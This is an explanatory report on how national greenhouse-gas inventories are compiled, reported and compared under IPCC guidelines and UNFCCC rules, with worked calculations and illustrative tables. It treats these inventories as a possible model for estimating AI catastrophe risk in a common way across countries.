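# National greenhouse-gas inventories and their expert review as a precedent for measuring AI risk in common

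## How countries came to count emissions by one method

A national greenhouse-gas inventory is a country's yearly estimate of the greenhouse gases that human activity on its territory releases into the air or removes from it. Governments compile these inventories under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement. They calculate the estimates using manuals from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the scientific body that the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme established in 1988. They report the results in common tables, which international teams of experts check against the agreed rules.

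The inventory system is relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence because states may one day want to agree how much risk of catastrophe from advanced AI they will tolerate, and they have no shared way of estimating it. Experts disagree widely about the risk. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), which compares the international AI summits with the climate conferences, contrasts the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who regards AI as a potential threat to humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such claims "complete B.S." Governments could still sign an agreement despite such disagreement, but two that promised to keep the risk below some level could not tell whether they had promised the same thing. States overcame a similar difficulty with emission inventories. No single instrument can measure a country's emissions, but states with very different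 resources estimate them using the same manual. The comparison is limited because an inventory describes a past year, whereas a risk estimate is a forecast.

### Who counts, and who sets the rules

In a primer on its inventory methods, the IPCC (2008) defines an inventory as covering the human-caused emissions and removals of specified gases, from all sectors, in a given area over a given period. The area is the national territory plus the offshore waters under the country's jurisdiction, and the period is a calendar year. The sectors are energy, industrial processes and product use, agriculture together with forestry and other land use, and waste. Compilers usually estimate emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the emissions per unit of that activity, in as much detail as the national data allow.

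Some of the boundaries are set purely by agreement. All carbon that managed land emits or absorbs counts as human-caused, because nobody can cleanly separate the effects of management from those of weather. Carbon dioxide from a car counts toward the country that sold the fuel, even if the driver then crosses a border. National totals exclude emissions from fuel used in international shipping and aviation. A United Nations paper records that negotiators had settled on this exclusion before the convention's first conference. Every revision of the manual since then has kept it.

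Each government estimates its own country's emissions. The convention's secretariat receives, passes on and publishes the reports, and helps developing countries compile them. Its listed functions do not include estimating emissions. The IPCC writes the methods and accepts them as technically sound, but they bind countries only once the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, decides that countries are to use them. The Conference takes advice on these decisions from a subsidiary body of government experts.

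The treaty's Annex I lists the developed countries and a group of formerly planned economies, and these "Annex I parties" have stricter duties than other members. Under the treaty text in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994), every party owes an inventory, though only "to the extent its capacities permit". Annex I parties had six months from the treaty's entry into force to send a first report. Other parties had three years from either entry into force or the date when funding became available, and the least developed countries could report when they chose. A wealthier subset of the developed countries undertook to pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports. If a government marked information as confidential, the secretariat would aggregate it before any reviewing body saw it. All other material became public on submission.

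### Inventory guidelines and assessment reports

People who propose "an IPCC for AI" usually have in mind the panel's assessment reports, the large periodic surveys of climate science for which it is best known. Three working groups write these reports, which review published research on the causes of climate change, its likely effects and the options for dealing with it. A separate task force oversees the inventory guidelines, which show government statisticians how to calculate emissions, such as tonnes of methane from a cattle census. The IPCC says the task force's objectives are to develop an internationally agreed methodology and software for calculating and reporting national emissions, and to get countries to use that methodology.

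The guidelines turn some of the science in the assessment reports into a procedure, taking from them the list of gases to count and the factors for adding those gases together. To add methane to carbon dioxide, for example, a compiler needs methane's global warming potential, which expresses the warming effect of a tonne of methane in terms of carbon dioxide over a chosen number of years.

AI already has something like the IPCC's assessment reports. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the work of 96 experts, surveyed risks from chemical weapons to loss of control. Perlo quotes its finding that some experts place societal-scale harm decades away and others within a few years. A survey of this kind doesn't give governments a procedure for producing their own estimates in a form other governments could check. The IPCC's inventory guidelines are a closer precedent for that task,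 but they have received much less attention.

### The first guidelines, 1991 to 1995

Work on a common method began before any treaty required one. By the time of the Second World Climate Conference, in Geneva in late 1990, the need for a standard way of compiling national inventories was obvious, according to the preface of the IPCC's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory Reporting Instructions* (1995). With support from the United States, Britain and Norway, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Energy Agency produced a compendium of methods for six gases or groups of gases, including carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. They left out chlorofluorocarbons because states already accounted for those under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. Experts, many from countries outside the OECD, reviewed the compendium in Paris in February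 1991. A month later the IPCC adopted a slightly modified version as the starting point for its own guidelines.

Countries adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, and about 150 signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June. It entered into force on 21 March 1994, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification (United Nations, 1992). Article 4 obliges all parties to develop, update and publish national inventories "using comparable methodologies to be agreed upon by the Conference of the parties". States committed to comparability while a technical programme was still drafting the method, and they gave the first conference the job of agreeing on it.

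Meanwhile the programme tested the draft. By early 1994 national experts had compiled nearly fifty trial inventories from 35 countries, most for the year 1988, and the text was revised in light of the difficulties they met. Workshops took place in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe. The organisers then circulated the full draft for review in the six UN languages. The IPCC adopted the result in Nairobi in November 1994 and published it in 1995 as three volumes: instructions for reporting, a workbook for countries with no experience of inventories, and a reference manual. The volumes were loose-leaf so that users could insert updates.

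The 1995 guidelines standardized how countries reported their emissions more than how they estimated them. The guidelines offered simple default methods for the major sources and discussed more detailed ones, and a country could choose among them according to its needs and means. Whichever methods it chose, it was to set out and document its estimates in the same reporting framework as every other country.

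The first Conference of the Parties met in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. The draft decision that went to it, in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Matters relating to commitments* (1995), was less strict than the convention's language might suggest. Under the draft, Annex I parties should use the IPCC guidelines, but a party with an established and comparable method could keep it if it documented the data and used the standard tables. Other parties should use the guidelines, or simplified defaults, "as appropriate and to the extent possible". The draft also recommended a 100-year time horizon for parties that chose to convert other gases into carbon-dioxide equivalents. The choice of horizon is partly a matter of policy, since it changes the weight of methane against carbon dioxide.

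### Aims, then binding targets

In 1995, the first session of the UNFCCC's Conference of the Parties adopted both the Berlin Mandate, which opened negotiations on stronger commitments for developed countries, and a decision on methods. They are decisions 1 and 4 in the *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its first session*. Perlo cites the Berlin Mandate as evidence that governments can decide to act while scientific opinion is still forming, and urges AI negotiators to do the same, but leaves the decision on methods out of the comparison.

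Developed countries already had a non-binding goal. Under Article 4 of the convention, Annex I parties were to report their policies and projected emissions "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", and the article elsewhere mentions the end of the decade. In Berlin the parties concluded that this aim was inadequate. The European Community had gone further, with an objective of holding carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to the 1990 level, which the Council of the European Union traces to conclusions of 29 October 1990.

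The IPCC revised the manual during the Berlin Mandate talks and approved the revision in Mexico City in September 1996. According to the UNFCCC (1996), the work involved seven expert groups and more than 200 scientists and technical specialists, about half of them from developing countries. The *Introduction to the Reference Manual*, part of the 1996 text, names the OECD report of 1991 and the 1995 guidelines among the works it builds on. Some later accounts nevertheless treat the 1996 text as the original. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, gives the *Revised 1996 IPCC Guidelines* as the first version. Anyone drawing lessons from that sequence would miss most of the interval between the first agreed method and the first binding targets.

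Those targets came in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997. Annex I parties undertook to limit their emissions over the five years from 2008 to 2012, with a view to bringing their combined total at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The United Nations (1997) text defines each country's limit, its "assigned amount", by a formula in Article 3:

assigned amount = 5 × (the country's percentage in Annex B) × (its emissions in 1990)

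A country with a percentage of 92 and 1990 emissions of 100 million tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent could thus emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. Some formerly planned economies could use a different base year, and any Annex I party could use 1995 for three families of fluorinated industrial gases. The 1996 revision of the guidelines added methods for those gases, which the 1995 version lacked. Because the formula uses the 1990 inventory, a country's target could not be calculated in tonnes until the country had a usable estimate for that year.

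The protocol also made the method more binding. Each Annex I party had to have a national system for estimating emissions in place a year before the commitment period began. It had to use methods that the IPCC had accepted and the Conference of the Parties had agreed on. The IPCC notes that the Kyoto conference confirmed these to be the methods of the 1996 revision. If a party departed from them, its figures could be adjusted. A later change of method could be used to judge compliance only for commitment periods that the parties adopted after the change. Without that rule, an improvement in the science could have moved a country into or out of compliance partway through a commitment period.

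Going by these dates, agreement on method came well before binding targets. The Paris meeting took place almost seven years before Kyoto, and the IPCC adopted the first guidelines three years before Kyoto. Looser goals, however, came before the guidelines. The European Community set its objective nearly four months before the Paris meeting, and the convention's 1990-level aim came two and a half years before the first guidelines. The method was also still incomplete when the binding targets were set. In 1997 the parties fixed their percentages without settling which activities would count, or how, for agricultural soils and for land use beyond planting and clearing forests. The chronology cannot establish whether the early work on method helped make the targets possible.

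The duties to count emissions and to cut them also come from separate treaties. The United States ratified the convention in October 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and China joined both without taking on a Kyoto target. Both countries still had to submit inventories under the convention.

### Later revisions and the Paris rules

After Kyoto, the IPCC set up a task force devoted to inventories in October 1998. A year later, a support unit in Japan took over the programme that one of the IPCC's working groups had run with the OECD and the International Energy Agency since 1991. Expert meetings in Paris, Washington, Wageningen and Prague between October 1998 and April 1999 prepared the "good practice guidance" of 2000, and a companion volume on land use followed in 2003. The IPCC describes good practice as procedures for producing inventories that are neither over- nor underestimates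 so far as anyone can judge, with uncertainties as small as practicable. The guidance supplemented the 1996 guidelines, which remained in force.

In 2002 the parties invited the IPCC to rewrite the guidelines in full. More than 250 authors, nominated by governments and international organisations, worked through over 6,000 comments from two rounds of review, and the IPCC accepted the new guidelines in Mauritius in April 2006. Its acceptance did not yet oblige any country to use them. The Conference of the Parties did not adopt the reporting rules and tables that put the 2006 guidelines into use for Annex I parties until its nineteenth session, in 2013 (UNFCCC, 2014). The Kyoto Protocol's rule against changing methods within a commitment period was probably one reason for the delay.

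The Paris Agreement of December 2015 lets each country set its own emission target, whereas at Kyoto the parties had negotiated a table of percentages. Inventory duties, however, became more uniform. The detailed reporting rules, which the parties adopted in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, require developed and developing countries alike to use the 2006 guidelines, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it. In Berlin in 1995, the draft had asked developing countries only to do what they could.

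In May 2019 the IPCC issued a refinement that updates parts of the 2006 guidelines, so compilers read the two together. The task force has since begun another manual, which the IPCC lists for 2027, on short-lived climate forcers. These are pollutants that affect the climate but stay in the air for a comparatively short time, and they include carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. The 1991 compendium had covered those two, but the 2006 guidelines referred compilers to other manuals for them.

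## How an emission is calculated: the basic equation and the three tiers

Compilers calculate most of the figures in a national inventory from statistics on fuel sales, industrial output and livestock, and measure few of them at the source. The basic equation is:

emission = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the amount of an emitting activity in a given year, such as the coal that power stations burned or the number of dairy cows. The emission factor is the average amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases. A country with a million dairy cows that emit an average of 100 kilograms of methane each a year would report 100,000 tonnes from them.

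The two terms must measure energy on the same basis. Statisticians can express the energy in a fuel as its gross calorific value, which is all the heat it gives off, or as its net calorific value, which leaves out the heat that goes into vaporising water. The net value is about 5 per cent lower for coal and oil and about 10 per cent lower for most gas. Multiplying gross energy by a factor meant for net energy would overstate emissions by roughly those percentages. *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice* (Chen and Brauch, 2021), a study for the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, found that Japan and the United States use gross values while Australia and Germany use net ones.

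Measurement enters the calculation mainly through the emission factor. *Emissions from Livestock and Manure Management* (Gavrilova, Leip and colleagues, 2019), the livestock chapter of the IPCC's 2019 refinement, describes how researchers measure methane from cattle by keeping the animals in respiration chambers or, if they are grazing, by using a tracer gas. Compilers then apply results from a small number of animals to a national herd.

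How well an average factor works depends on the gas. Carbon dioxide from burning depends mainly on the carbon in the fuel, so the IPCC considers an estimate from total fuel use and average carbon content fairly accurate. Methane and nitrous oxide from a boiler depend on its technology and how its operators run it, and they vary a good deal between installations and over time. Applying the method to AI would require a factor as dependable as the one for carbon dioxide. States could count an activity such as the computing power developers use to train models, but nobody has measured how much harm to expect per unit of computing power the way chemists have measured the carbon in coal.

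### One boiler, three tiers

The guidelines contain methods for most sources at three levels of detail, or tiers. At Tier 1 the compiler multiplies national statistics by default factors from the guidelines, and at Tier 2 by factors specific to the country. Tier 3 covers detailed models and data from individual plants.

This example uses a power-station boiler that burns 10,000 terajoules of lignite (brown coal) in a year. A terajoule is a trillion joules. The guidelines give a default of 27.6 tonnes of carbon per terajoule, while Chen and Brauch report an average of 30.28 in Germany's inventory. If all the carbon burns, each tonne becomes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the ratio of the two molecular weights. This report has no published measurement for a single boiler, so the Tier 3 row below uses an assumed laboratory result of 29.5 for this boiler's own lignite.

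| Method | Carbon factor (t C/TJ) | CO₂ factor (t CO₂/TJ) | CO₂ from 10,000 TJ (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, IPCC default | 27.6 | 101.2 | 1,012,000 |
| Tier 2, German inventory | 30.28 | 111.0 | 1,110,000 |
| Tier 3, assumed plant test | 29.5 | 108.2 | 1,082,000 |

The boiler burns the same fuel in every row, yet the Tier 2 estimate is almost 10 per cent higher than the Tier 1 estimate. Germany uses its own factor because sulphur content affects the energy in the fuel and varies more in lignite than in hard coal. German compilers therefore evaluate lignite by mining district. A plant that burns coal from one district can still differ from the national average, so a compiler with plant data might move to Tier 3.

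The German inventory for 2018 shows the effect of the extra detail in road transport. For carbon dioxide from petrol, the compilers used one factor, 75.29 tonnes per terajoule, for all vehicles. For methane they used Tier 3, with separate factors of 5.25 kilograms per terajoule for cars, 12.45 for light trucks and 132.16 for motorcycles. Motorcycles burned under 3 per cent of the petrol but emitted about 40 per cent of the methane. If the compilers had applied the car factor to all petrol, they would have reported about 3.6 thousand tonnes of methane instead of almost 6 thousand.

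### Cattle, where the factor is itself a calculation

A Tier 1 estimate of the methane from cattle digestion needs only a count of the animals and a default emission factor for their region. Gavrilova and colleagues set the default for a dairy cow at 138 kilograms of methane a year in North America, 126 in Western Europe, 93 in Eastern Europe, 76 in Africa and 73 in the Indian subcontinent. Much of the difference arises because cows that are bigger or give more milk eat more.

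If compilers use the same default factor every year, their estimate changes only with the number of animals and does not reflect changes in how farmers breed or feed them. The 2019 refinement partly addresses this with an intermediate step, Tier 1a, which has separate defaults for high- and low-productivity farming. In Africa these are 86 and 66 kilograms per cow. A country with a million dairy cows, a fifth of them on high-productivity farms, would report 70,000 tonnes at Tier 1a and 76,000 at Tier 1. If half the herd later moved to high-productivity farms, the Tier 1a estimate would rise to 76,000 tonnes, while the Tier 1 estimate would not change.

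Tier 2 replaces the regional default with a factor that the compiler works out from the animals' diet:

emission factor = gross energy intake × (Yₘ ÷ 100) × 365 ÷ 55.65

Gross energy intake is the energy in a cow's daily feed, in megajoules. Yₘ, the methane conversion factor, is the percentage of that energy that leaves the animal as methane. A kilogram of methane contains 55.65 megajoules, so dividing by 55.65 converts the energy into kilograms of methane. For cows that give 5,000 to 8,500 kilograms of milk a year, the guidelines suggest a Yₘ of 6.3 percent. With an intake of 305 megajoules a day, chosen here for illustration, such a cow emits 126 kilograms of methane a year, which happens to equal the Western European default. A Yₘ of 5.7 percent, the value for the most productive cows on highly digestible feed, would lower the result to 114 kilograms for the same intake.

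Compilers at Tier 3 model digestion itself. The Netherlands does this for its dairy cattle, and the United States uses similar models to refine Yₘ for different states. The detail can matter. In one experiment that Gavrilova and colleagues cite, Yₘ for grass silage ranged from 5.5 to 6.9, depending on how mature the grass was when cut and how much the animals ate.

### Where default factors come from, and who may replace them

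The accuracy of default emission factors depends on the measurements behind them, which come unevenly from around the world. Chen and Brauch trace most of the carbon factors for fuels to OECD countries' energy balances for 1990–1991 and several other studies. They object that fuels have changed since then and that factors from OECD countries may not suit the rest of the world.

For livestock, the guidelines take some defaults from the literature and calculate others by applying the Tier 2 method to regional data. The 2019 default for the share of feed energy that sheep turn into methane, 6.7 per cent, is the mean of measurements from a single country, New Zealand, while the value for goats draws on 65 studies from a range of countries. The guidelines keep the 2006 value for dairy cows with low milk yields because there was too little reliable data to revise it, and they describe the data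 on tropical cattle grazing poor forage as very sparse. Defaults therefore tend to be weakest for the kinds of farming found in many countries that have no emission factors of their own.

The IPCC also keeps an emission factor database, which holds country-specific values alongside the defaults and accepts data from specialists. For example, the researcher Kazunari Kainou calculated the energy and carbon content of Japan's fuels from physical and chemical measurements, at the request of Japanese ministries. He sent the results to the database, where they became gross-calorific factors for use only in Japan.

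A country's own compilers decide whether to replace a default, and they must be able to defend the decision. Gavrilova and colleagues want Tier 3 methods to go through wide international peer review, such as the review for journal publication. For feed additives and selective breeding that reduce methane, they say compilers should also have peer-reviewed evidence that the technique works in the field, and should apply the reduction only to animals whose farmers have demonstrably adopted it. A treaty on AI risk would need a similar rule if states were to lower their risk estimates because of safety measures.

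Even using a default factor requires some justification. A compiler should compare the weight, growth and milk yield of the country's animals with the values used to derive the default, rather than pick a factor by region alone. In its training material, the GHG Management Institute, which teaches inventory methods, tells reviewers to check for the same match.

In *the Netherlands list of fuels January 2026* (2026), the Dutch enterprise agency, RVO, marks each value for a fuel as country-specific or as an IPCC default. The same fuel can have both. For the group "other liquid biofuels", the energy content of 36.0 megajoules per kilogram is a Dutch figure, while the emission factor of 79.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule is the IPCC default. RVO revises the factor for waste every year, and uses the 2024 value for 2025 and 2026 until newer data arrive. According to RVO's *Methodology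 descriptions*, five public reports document the methods, activity data and factors behind the Dutch inventory.

### Decision trees and key categories

Higher tiers cost more because they require more data collection. The guidelines therefore contain decision trees, which are flow charts for choosing a tier based on the available data and the importance of the source. For methane from cattle digestion, a compiler uses Tier 3 if the country has its own Tier 3 method, and Tier 2 if it has only detailed data on the animals and their feed. If it has neither, the compiler should collect the data for Tier 2 when livestock digestion is a key category and cattle account for at least 25 to 30 per cent of that category's emissions. Otherwise, Tier 1 or 1a is enough.

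A key category is a source or sink that weighs heavily on the national total, on its trend or on its uncertainty. The standard way to find the key categories appears in Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater's *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (2019), another chapter of the refinement. The compiler divides each category by the sum of all categories, ranks the results from largest to smallest and adds them up until they reach 95 per cent:

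share of category x = |emissions or removals of x| ÷ sum of |emissions or removals| over all categories

The absolute-value bars make a removal count as a positive number, so that a large forest sink does not cancel out large sources in the sum. The table below shows the calculation for an invented country, in thousand tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent.

| Category | 1990 | Latest year | Share of latest year | Running total | Share of change since 1990 |
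|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power, CO₂ | 500 | 400 | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Road transport, CO₂ | 200 | 300 | 30% | 70% | 31% |
| Forest land, CO₂ | −100 | −150 | 15% | 85% | 16% |
| Cattle digestion, methane | 90 | 80 | 8% | 93% | 3% |
| Landfill, methane | 60 | 40 | 4% | 97% | 6% |
| Cement, CO₂ | 20 | 20 | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| Nitric acid, nitrous oxide | 50 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 13% |

The first five categories are key by size, since landfill takes the running total past 95 per cent. The last column is for the trend test, which finds categories that are small today but have changed a lot. The compiler takes the change in each category since the base year, ignores its sign and divides it by the sum of all the changes. Ranked this way, coal, road transport, forest, nitric acid and landfill together pass 95 per cent. Nitric acid becomes a key category although it now accounts for only 1 per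 cent by size. Cattle digestion fails the trend test but stays on the list because of its size.

Finland's inventory for 2016, the worked example in the refinement, shows the same pattern. Thirty-one categories pass the size test and 32 pass the trend test, and many pass both. Forest land ranks first on both tests, and its removals of 35.8 million tonnes make up 32 per cent of the sum. Coal and other solid fuels in the energy industries come second by size, with 8 per cent. Nitrous oxide from nitric acid production fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1990 to 0.2 million in 2016, which is too little to pass the size test, but it ranks ninth by trend.

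Compilers with good information on errors can also weight each category by its uncertainty, in which case the cut-off is 90 per cent, according to the GHG Management Institute. In Finland, this shortens the list ranked by size to 16 categories. Carbon dioxide from long-established cropland moves up from fifth place to second, and solid fuels in the energy industries drop off the list, because Finland's estimates of emissions from coal are much more certain than those from soils. The weighting directs money to the estimates that most need improving, which are often not the largest.

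A compiler needs an inventory to find out which categories should get good methods, so the IPCC has a country without one make Tier 1 estimates first and rank those. Compilers can also add categories by judgement, for example where they expect emissions to grow quickly.

A country that lacks the means for a higher tier may use Tier 1 even for a key category. Goodwin and colleagues ask it to document the reason and prioritise that category for improvement. The GHG Management Institute adds, in its reviewer course *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance*, that the country should show it is taking steps to collect the missing data. The Paris rules also allow developing countries to use a cut-off lower than 95 per cent when identifying key categories.

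Rich countries mix tiers as well. Chen and Brauch found that Germany uses Tier 3 for aviation, based on the distances flown by each type of aircraft, but Tier 1 for oil exploration, because it lacks measurements at individual wells. The United States uses Tier 1 for methane and nitrous oxide from most fuel burning, while Japan mostly uses Tier 3.

### How much the choice of method matters

Chen and Brauch see this freedom as a weakness. They compared the inventories of Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, and concluded that countries can apply the guidelines in good faith and still report very different emissions. Their main evidence is a case study of the German iron and steel industry from 2005 to 2009.

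They calculated the industry's carbon dioxide emissions twice from the same official fuel statistics, once with IPCC default factors (Tier 1) and once with German factors (Tier 2). They then compared both results with the figure in Germany's inventory, which its compilers calculate by their own method. The Tier 2 result was roughly 5 per cent above the Tier 1 result and roughly 15 per cent above the reported figure. For every 100 tonnes Germany reported, Tier 2 gave about 115 and Tier 1 about 110.

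The 5 per cent gap is a fair test of the emission factors because nothing else changed. Chen and Brauch's explanation of the gap is less convincing. They use natural gas as their example, but the German gas factors they quote, 55.7 to 55.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, are below the default of 56.1, so they would make the Tier 2 result lower. Some other fuel must account for the difference.

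The 15 per cent gap is harder to interpret. Germany's method sorts part of the industry's emissions by product, such as pig iron and sinter, while the Tier 2 calculation sorts everything by fuel. Germany also uses different activity data, and a lower emission factor for the hard coal that steelmakers use than for other hard coal. The gap could come from any of these, or from a difference in which emissions each calculation covers. Chen and Brauch say they did not try to make a complete estimate for the industry, so their result doesn't establish that Germany underreports its steel emissions.

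Their own figures suggest that the problem is much smaller for national totals. When they replaced national carbon factors with IPCC defaults for the fuels where the two differed most, Japan's total rose by 0.26 per cent and that of the United States by 1 per cent. They report a 2.11 per cent increase for German lignite, but the default is lower than the German factor, so the total must fall. These tests cover only carbon dioxide from selected fuels, the part of an inventory where factors are most dependable. The cattle and motorcycle examples suggest that methane estimates could change by much more.

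China, which Chen and Brauch examined as a developing country, chose its tiers much as developed countries do. It used Tier 2 for carbon dioxide from energy and Tier 3 for methane from rice. It also identified 40 key categories for 2010 and applied higher tiers and national factors to them. The faults they found were irregular reporting and incomplete documentation. By their count, China had reported inventories for only four years: 1994, 2005, 2012 and 2014. It reused the 2010 list of key categories for 2014 without a new analysis, and it did not document its methods for fluorinated gases. It had surveyed the energy content of the coal that its main sectors burn, which directly affects the estimate for its largest source, but had not published the results. Chen and Brauch still judged that China's data systems could support the fuller reports that developed countries submit.

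Their remedy is a consolidated framework for all countries, with a best practice for each category and continued periodic updates of the defaults. But a single method would be too demanding for some countries or too crude for others. Requiring Tier 2 for cattle would leave a government with only a livestock census unable to report at all, while requiring Tier 1 everywhere would make Germany apply a lignite factor that it knows is about 9 per cent too low. With tiers, a country can start from the statistics it has and improve the estimates that matter most. Research institutes can help with these improvements. *Protocol for a Tier 2 approach to generate region-specific enteric methane emission factors*, for instance, sets out a procedure for cattle on smallholder farms, where few records exist. States that wanted a common estimate of AI risk would also differ in capacity, since some could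 test advanced models themselves and others could not.

Chen and Brauch also make a narrower proposal that would keep the tiers. They recommend that countries develop their own methods for fuel combustion, explain how these differ from the IPCC's, and also publish the results that the IPCC's tiers would have given. For the lignite boiler, Germany would report 1.11 million tonnes as its best estimate and list the default result of 1.01 million beside it. Other governments could then compare countries using common factors without requiring any of them to give up better data. The extra work would fall mostly on countries that already have the statistics to do it.

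## What makes two countries' figures comparable

Under the tier system, Germany can calculate the emissions of a lignite boiler from its own measurements, while a country with only national fuel statistics uses a default factor. The climate regime still treats the two results as comparable, because it defines comparability by the procedure countries follow. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014) has parties make their estimates comparable by using the methods and formats the Conference has agreed on and by sorting sources and sinks into the same categories. All three tiers count as agreed methods.

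*Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (Rypdal, Paciornik and colleagues, 2006) sets out four other qualities that an inventory should have besides comparability. Transparency means that compilers document their data and methods well enough for outsiders to understand how they reached the figures. Completeness means that the inventory covers all relevant sources, sinks and gases. Consistency means that compilers use the same methods and data sources for every year of a country's inventory, as far as they can, so that differences between years reflect real differences in emissions. Accuracy means that the estimates are neither too high nor too low, so far as anyone can judge.

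Figures can be comparable without being accurate. Suppose two African countries each have a million dairy cows and use the default factor of 76 kilograms of methane per cow, so both report 76,000 tonnes. If the cows in both countries really emit 90 kilograms each, both inventories are about 16 per cent too low, but they correctly show that the herds emit the same amount. If the true figures are 90 and 70 kilograms, the inventories still show equal emissions, although one herd emits almost 30 per cent more than the other. In both cases the figures are comparable by the regime's definition, because both compilers followed the agreed method.

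A country's figure can be accurate and still not be comparable with other countries' figures. In a training example from the GHG Management Institute, a country counts every flight by a foreign airline as international and every flight by its own airlines as domestic. Its figure for total aviation fuel may be accurate. But other countries divide flights by route, and only domestic flights enter the national total, so its national total covers a different set of flights from theirs.

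If governments agreed on a common test for dangerous abilities in AI models, they would run into the first of these problems. A flaw in the test would affect every country's result, so agreement among the results would not reveal it.

### How to read a reporting table

Every party enters its estimates in the same set of tables. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006) describes the IPCC's version. Summary tables give the national totals, sectoral tables break them down by category, and background tables put the activity data next to the resulting emissions. Further tables cover trends, uncertainties and key categories. The rows are categories of source or sink, and the columns are mostly gases. The usual unit is the gigagram (a thousand tonnes).

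The extract below is for an invented country, in thousand tonnes of each gas.

| Category | Carbon dioxide | Methane | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 9,400 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Railways | IE | IE | IE |
| Coal mining | NO | NO | NO |
| Nitric acid production | NA | NA | C |
| Cattle digestion | NA | 100 | NA |
| Industrial wastewater | NA | NE | NE |
| International aviation (outside the total) | 1,150 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

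The letters are notation keys, which compilers use where they have no number to enter. The compiler has entered "IE" (included elsewhere) for trains because this country's fuel statistics don't separate their diesel from that of lorries, so both are counted under road transport. "NO" (not occurring) means that the country has no coal mines, and "NA" (not applicable) means that the activity exists but doesn't emit that gas. The country's only nitric acid plant is marked "C" (confidential) because competitors could work out its production from its emissions, which the compiler has added to another row. "NE" (not estimated) means that the wastewater probably emits methane and nitrous oxide but nobody has calculated how much.

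If the compiler left these cells blank, readers could not tell a true zero from an omission. The notation keys show how each gap affects the national total. "NO" (not occurring) and "NA" (not applicable) both count as zero, and the total already includes emissions marked "IE" (included elsewhere) or "C" (confidential). Only "NE" (not estimated) makes the total too low, and it shows other governments where to look for the missing emissions. A country that had never tested its AI models for some hazard could make the same kind of entry in a shared table, where a blank might be mistaken for a finding of no risk.

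The Paris rules, set out in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), require a country to explain each gap in its inventory. A category is small enough to be marked "NE" (not estimated) only if its likely emissions are below 0.05 per cent of the national total, excluding land use, or 500,000 tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. Together, the categories left out for this reason must stay below 0.1 per cent of that total. For New Zealand, which emitted 75.8 million tonnes in 2024, the limits are about 38,000 tonnes for one category and 76,000 tonnes for all the omitted categories together. Developing countries that need flexibility can use limits twice as high. Once a country has estimated a category, it must keep reporting it for as long as the emissions continue.

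Some of this information disappears when others compile the tables. In the UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026), a dash can mean either that data were unavailable or that the country used a notation key. Belarus has dashes for fluorinated gases in every year, and readers have to check its own tables to find out why. The United States has dashes throughout because it had not submitted an inventory.

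The background tables allow a further check. Dividing the 100,000 tonnes of methane from cattle by the size of the herd gives the average emission factor, even if the compiler used a complicated Tier 3 model. If the herd is a million animals, the factor is 100 kilograms per animal, and a reader can compare it with those of countries with similar farms.

### What the national total includes

The totals also depend on conventions for assigning emissions to countries. The main convention is territorial, so if a German steelworks exports its steel to France, the emissions from making it count in Germany. A country can therefore lower its total by closing a steelworks and importing the steel, even if the foreign plant pollutes more. An inventory based on consumption would assign those emissions to the importing country, but its compilers would need production data from every country that the steel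 and other imports come from. A territorial inventory relies mostly on statistics that a government can collect at home about activities it can regulate.

*Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) explains that carbon dioxide from wood burned for energy does not count in the energy sector. Compilers record it for information only, to avoid counting the same carbon twice, because the land use sector already covers the carbon lost from the forest. A power station that burns imported wood pellets adds no carbon dioxide to its own country's total. The loss appears in the inventory of the country that felled the trees, provided that country estimates its forest carbon losses properly. Methane and nitrous oxide from burning the wood do count in the country that burns it.

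Countries report emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping in two separate entries outside the national total. These emissions occur largely over the high seas or other countries, and the parties have never agreed how to divide them. The exclusion has grown more important. According to the UNFCCC, Annex I parties' emissions from this fuel rose between 1990 and 2024, while their combined national totals without land use fell by 31.0 per cent.

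Land use makes the largest difference to many countries' results, so the secretariat publishes every total both with and without it. Between 1990 and 2024, Australia's emissions rose by 19.0 per cent excluding land use but fell by 24.3 per cent including it. Finland's fell by 45.3 per cent excluding land use but rose by 14.4 per cent including it. Which of the two countries has done better since 1990 therefore depends on whether land use is counted, and both totals follow the agreed rules.

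### Managed land and the gap with global models

The rule that all emissions and removals on managed land count as human-caused is an approximation, which Goodwin and colleagues call the managed land proxy. If a storm flattens a managed forest, the carbon it loses goes into the inventory. The guidelines assume that natural variation will average out over time. The 2019 refinement lets countries report emissions from natural disturbances, such as wildfires, separately, as long as they still report the full figure.

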